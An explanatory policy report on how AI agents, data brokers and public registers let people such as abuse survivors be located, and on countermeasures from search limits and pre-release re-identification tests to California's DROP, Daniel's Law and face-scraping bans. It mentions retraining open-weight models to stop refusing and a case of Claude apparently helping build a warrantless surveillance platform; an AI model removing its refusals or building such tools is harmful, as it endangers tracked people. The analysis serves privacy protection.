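A system that protects a list of people can also be used to watch them. *ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents* (Loftus, 2026) reports that a leaked memo told staff the technology would protect them, but that some employees feared the agency could use it to root out whistleblowers.

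### Limits, hotlines and tests before release

AI developers could limit bulk searches without keeping a list of protected people. Suppose a service let each account search for ten private individuals a month. A government that wanted 10,000 dossiers in a month would need 1,000 accounts, and an employer investigating 30 suspects would need three. An abuser looking for one woman would never reach the limit. A limit like this would therefore protect dissidents and, to some extent, whistleblowers, but would hardly help abuse survivors. It would also slow down a reporter checking hundreds of names in leaked company records, so newsrooms might need a higher limit.

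A hotline would suit shelters and protection programmes better. Staff who noticed an assistant revealing a confidential address could ask the developer to fix the fault, save the relevant records and look for the account that had searched for the address. They could often describe the fault without naming a client, for instance by reporting that the assistant treats a particular kind of company address as a home.

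An abuser might call the hotline pretending to work for a shelter. The company should verify callers through established organizations and never confirm whether anyone has searched for a particular person. The hotline's main weakness is that someone has to notice the problem before they can report it.

Companies that publish conversations or interviews can test them for re-identification before release. Li's attempts to identify scientists in interviews Anthropic published cost less than 50 cents each, so four attempts on all 1,250 interviews would have cost under $2,500. A company that knows who took part also has the correct answers, which Li lacked, so it could measure precision and recall, then remove or rewrite the interviews whose participants were identified.

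Before releasing a dataset of interviews, a company should test whether the strongest AI agent available, with web access, can identify the participants. It should delete the results afterwards, because they amount to a list of names. A dataset that passes is safe only from current systems, because newer models are likely to identify more people. Nobody can recall a dataset once others have copied it, so the most sensitive interviews are safer released as summaries or shared only with researchers who have signed an agreement.

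### What open-weight models put beyond reach

Most of these measures depend on the developer running the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without an account, so the developer has nothing to monitor or ban. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The acceptable use policy for Meta's Llama 3 models prohibits collecting or inferring private information about people without the legal right to do so, but Meta can't see what people do with copies on their own computers.

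According to Anthropic, a single consultant used Claude to design and write the software for Mali's surveillance platform, which could produce a dossier on any phone number. At the operator's request, the part that wrote the dossiers did not require a warrant. The finished system used local models, so banning the consultant's account stopped further work with Claude but did not affect the system.

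Developers of open-weight models cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, but before release they can still test how well a model names people from memory and remove private individuals' details from its training data. Training data matters even when a model is offline, since open-weight models named some of Wen and Li's subjects without searching the web. Personal details would be difficult to remove completely, and removing them might weaken the model's knowledge of public figures.

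Closed services can still make searching harder for people without technical skills. A former partner who gets a refusal from a popular chatbot may not know how to set up an agent on his own computer. That protection would weaken if someone turned an open-weight model into a simple person-finding website, but a hosting company or payment processor could refuse to serve the site.

A local model also needs current information to find people. To locate a survivor who moved last month, it depends on search engines, face-search sites and data brokers that its developer doesn't control.

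## Which laws and data limits would make people harder to find?

Limits on collecting, selling and publishing addresses hinder seekers whichever AI model they use, including those who use no AI at all.

### How an address gets to a data broker

California law defines a data broker as a business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship, according to *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (“DROP”) Update and Presentation* (2025) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency. Most people have never dealt with the brokers that sell their addresses, so they don't know whom to ask for removal.

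Brokers buy addresses from companies and copy them from public registers. Suppose a survivor of domestic abuse buys a flat, and the county records the deed in her name. A broker downloads the county's deeds in bulk. It also buys a shop's customer list that includes her new address and a phone number she has had for ten years. An older record links that number to her former home, so the broker can work out which of several women with her name bought the flat. A people-search website then buys the merged profile, and her former husband finds the new address by searching for her name.

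Many kinds of business handle addresses. The defendants in the Third Circuit's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025) include the property website Zillow, the publisher Thomson Reuters, the site VoterRecords.com and several mailing-list companies. The plaintiffs accuse them of continuing to disclose addresses or phone numbers after receiving notices to stop. The stalker who shot at Judge Corrigan's house had paid less than two dollars for the address. Brokers can charge so little because they can sell the same record any number of times.

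Leaked databases are beyond the reach of these rules. In 2021 someone posted the phone numbers and other details of about 533 million Facebook users on a hacking forum. Scrapers had collected the data by misusing a tool for finding friends by phone number. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €265 million the following year, but the fine did not remove any copies of the data. An old leak won't contain the new address of someone who has since moved, but it may still give her birth date, relatives and long-held phone number.

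### Whom the laws protect

| Law | Who can rely on it | Who enforces it | Does it cover an abuse survivor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Delete Act | California residents | CalPrivacy | Yes, except for data from public records |
| New Jersey's Daniel's Law | Current and former judges, prosecutors, police officers and child-protection investigators, and close relatives living with them | The covered person, or a company that takes over the claim | Only if she or a relative at home has had one of those jobs |
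| EU AI Act's ban on face scraping | Anyone whose face a banned system collects | Regulators | Yes |
| EU data-protection law | People in the EU | Regulators and courts | Yes |
| Illinois's biometric privacy law | People whose face scans a private company collects in Illinois | Anyone affected, by suing | Yes, in Illinois |

### California's deletion system

Until this year, Californians who wanted brokers to stop selling their data had to ask each one. The state had registered more than 500, and some hid their opt-out forms from search results, according to The Markup's *How Californians can use a new state website* (2026). Since January, residents have been able to reach every registered broker with one request through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP. It works in four steps:

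1. The state checks that the person lives in California.
2. The person enters details such as a name, phone number and email address, which DROP turns into scrambled codes.
3. Each broker scrambles its own records in the same way and looks for matching codes.
4. The broker deletes what it must and reports the result as deleted, opted out of sale, exempt or not found.

Data brokers had to start processing deletion requests from California's DROP system on 1 August 2026. White, in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike*, reported that 30% had begun within a week. By the start of October, more than 550,000 people had signed up, about 1.4% of the state's population. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), 99% of them had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100 brokers. DROP covers more than 650 brokers.

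These early results show that the system works on a large scale, but not that it hides anyone's address. An abuser needs only one website that still lists it. If 20 sites sold a survivor's address and each independently had a 90% chance of removing it, the chance that all 20 would do so would be only about 12%. Brokers may also keep publicly available information, such as data from public records, so a broker that copied the survivor's address from her deed could report it as exempt and go on selling it.

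Brokers match requests mainly on details such as phone numbers and email addresses, so a request from a survivor who has changed both may match fewer old records. A dishonest broker could test names against the scrambled codes, as it could with a do-not-find list, but this list has half a million people on it, so the broker would learn little about whether someone is in danger.

California requires brokers to keep a list of people who asked for deletion and to delete any new information they obtain about them, so one request should be enough. Two months of results are too few to show whether brokers comply. In other states, people often pay removal services to send requests for them. In a 2024 Consumer Reports test on people-search sites, these services removed about a third of the listings within four months. Requests the testers sent by hand removed about 70%, more than any paid service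 did.

California has begun enforcing its rules on data brokers. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California takes historic action against data brokers* (2026), the state fined the Iowa broker LocateSmarter, which had failed to register on time and allegedly demanded the last four digits of people's Social Security numbers before letting them opt out. A broker that never registers receives no deletion requests, so the system depends on the state finding unregistered brokers.

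Other states have focused on sensitive data. A New Jersey law signed on 30 June 2026 sets a penalty of $50,000 for each sensitive record sold. Regulatory Oversight's *New Jersey Enacts the Nation's Costliest Data Broker Law Yet* (2026) lists health data, biometrics and precise location among the sensitive categories, but not home addresses. A broker could therefore face that penalty for selling the location history of a survivor's phone, but no such penalty for selling the survivor's home address. State officials told reporters that they would not enforce the law until the legislature fixed its defects, according to WilmerHale's *New Jersey Enacts Law Establishing Data Broker Registration Regime* (2026).

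### Daniel's Law and the free-speech objection

In 2020 a lawyer with a grudge found Judge Esther Salas's home address online, went to the house, killed her son Daniel and badly wounded her husband. New Jersey responded with Daniel's Law, which lets a person it covers send a company written notice to stop disclosing their home address or unlisted phone number. If the company still discloses it after ten business days, the person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

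The law has force because covered people can transfer their claims. About 19,000 have signed up with Atlas Data Privacy, which sends notices, sues companies that ignore them and shares any damages. A company that ignored notices from all 19,000 would owe at least $19 million. Two of the police and correctional officers suing alongside Atlas allege that people who stalked or threatened them got their addresses from brokers' websites.

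The companies accept that the law serves a compelling purpose, but argue that it punishes them for publishing true facts. American courts usually allow laws that restrict speech because of its content only if they are narrowly tailored. The Third Circuit added that companies might remove more than the law requires because they have only ten days to respond. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues in its *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform LLC* (2025) that courts should apply a less strict test to companies that sell personal data.

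The dispute is now largely about whether a company must be at fault to be liable. A federal district judge upheld Daniel's Law by reading it to require negligence. But the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously held in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2026) that a company owes actual damages regardless of its state of mind. It left the constitutional question to the Third Circuit, which was still considering the case in September. First Amendment experts quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* think the ruling has probably doomed the law.

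On 27 October another federal appeals court struck down West Virginia's version, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Court strikes down West Virginia law*. That law let officials sue a company without first telling it to stop, even if it did not know it was breaking the law. New Jersey requires notice, so a company that has received one knows whose address it must remove. New Jersey's lack of a fault requirement therefore matters mainly when a company misses the deadline by accident. The legislature could protect companies in that situation by restoring the negligence test it removed in 2022.

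The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argued in *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (2026) that West Virginia's law had no exemption for news and could discourage reporting on officials. This problem had already come up in New Jersey, where the journalist Charles Kratovil learned through a records request that New Brunswick's police director was registered to vote in Cape May, at the far end of the state. In *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025), the state's highest court rejected his claim that he could publish the street address, because reporting the town was enough to tell the story. That is a sensible limit, since readers need to know that an official lives far away but rarely need the house number.

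Legislators could add abuse survivors to Daniel's Law, but brokers would learn from each notice that the person at that address was in hiding. Giving everyone the same right would avoid this and spare survivors from proving their status to hundreds of companies. But that law would be harder to defend in an American court as narrowly tailored, because it would cover millions of people who face no particular danger.

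### Face scraping

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban protects people without requiring them to apply. But it covers building or expanding databases, so its wording may not stop someone from searching one that already exists.

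Collecting fines from companies abroad is difficult, as the case of Clearview AI shows. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it a total of nearly €100 million under data-protection law, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). France imposed a further fine because Clearview had not paid the first €20 million, Fortune (2024) reported. The Austrian privacy group noyb says the company ignores European fines and bans. Its criminal complaint also targets Clearview's managers, who might take the risk of prison more seriously than fines.

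In Britain, Clearview is still contesting a £7.5 million fine from 2022. The Court of Appeal scheduled three days of argument in October 2026 over whether British law applies to an American company with foreign police customers. The campaign group Privacy International argues that serving foreign police does not exempt a company (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview maintains that it does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

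Illinois may have done more than Europe to keep Clearview's search engine away from stalkers. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under the act by agreeing to stop offering its database to most private companies and individuals across the United States. Clearview, an American company, evidently responded more to the threat of damages in an American court than to European fines.

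The Illinois law has gaps too, since it exempts government bodies and contractors working for them. Private lawsuits also don't always serve the people they represent. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a separate settlement between Clearview and people whose photographs it had collected. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges objected because nobody representing the nationwide group had agreed to the settlement's "meager" benefits.

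### Registers and platforms

A property register can let people look up who owns a particular house, or which houses a particular person owns. The second kind of search is far more useful to an abuser. Many American counties let anyone search deeds by the owner's name. The land registry for England and Wales generally doesn't let strangers search for everything a person owns, but it does let the public look up a property's owner, so a neighbour with a boundary dispute can still find out whom to write to.

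Limits on bulk copying hinder brokers more than abusers. A program that looks up one entry a second could copy a register of a million entries in under 12 days. A limit of 100 lookups a day for each account would extend that to about 27 years, although someone with 1,000 accounts would need only ten days. An abuser needs just one lookup, so the limit wouldn't stop him from using the register, but it would make it harder for the broker he buys from to keep its copy up to date. Social networks could set similar limits on searches by phone number, which is how the Facebook leak began.

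Court files need redaction as well. In American federal criminal cases, lawyers must shorten home addresses to the city and state in their filings. The equivalent rule for civil cases covers Social Security numbers, birth dates and children's names, but not addresses. Under both rules, whoever files a document must redact it, so a careless lawyer can expose an opponent's witness. Courts could use software to flag addresses in new filings before publication, which would be far easier than recalling copies afterwards.

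Voter rolls are harder to restrict because campaigns need addresses and the public has an interest in checking who is registered. Britain lets people at risk register anonymously with evidence such as a court order or a statement from a refuge manager. Pennsylvania limits the posting of voter data online, and EPIC has urged the Third Circuit to uphold those limits. Campaigns and auditors can use a voter roll without putting everybody's address on a public website.

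### The most protection for the least loss

Extending deletion rights to home addresses that brokers copied from public records would probably do the most good for the least harm. It would remove the cheapest way to find a survivor while leaving the original record open to anyone with a reason to consult it. Creditors, people serving court papers and relatives who have lost touch would have more trouble finding people, but a state could forward their letters, as address confidentiality programmes already do for survivors. In the United States, the measure would have to withstand the free-speech challenge, and the case over Daniel's Law will show how hard that is.

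The next step would be to end name searches and bulk downloads for homes owned by individuals, though the public would lose more from this change. Reporters use name searches to find houses that officials have hidden, and researchers use bulk data to study who owns a city. Registers could keep company-owned property fully searchable and let reporters and researchers search the rest through logged accounts. Someone would then have to decide who counts as a reporter, which is a dangerous power to give a government. The log could also reveal whom a newspaper was investigating, so courts should control access to it.

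Restricting face search to police and a few licensed users would take a powerful tool away from abusers, but it would also have blocked the journalists' search for Daniela Klette. Letting people search only for their own faces would preserve the use that PimEyes advertises. The service would need to check that the searcher is the person in the photograph, and a man with a video of his ex-wife might get past a weak check.

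None of these measures would do much to stop police from tracing criminals, because police can get addresses from utilities, banks and phone companies with a court order. They would also do little against a cartel that buys leaked data or bribes an official. They cannot remove the copies that brokers and thieves already hold, so a survivor's next address would be much better protected than her present one.
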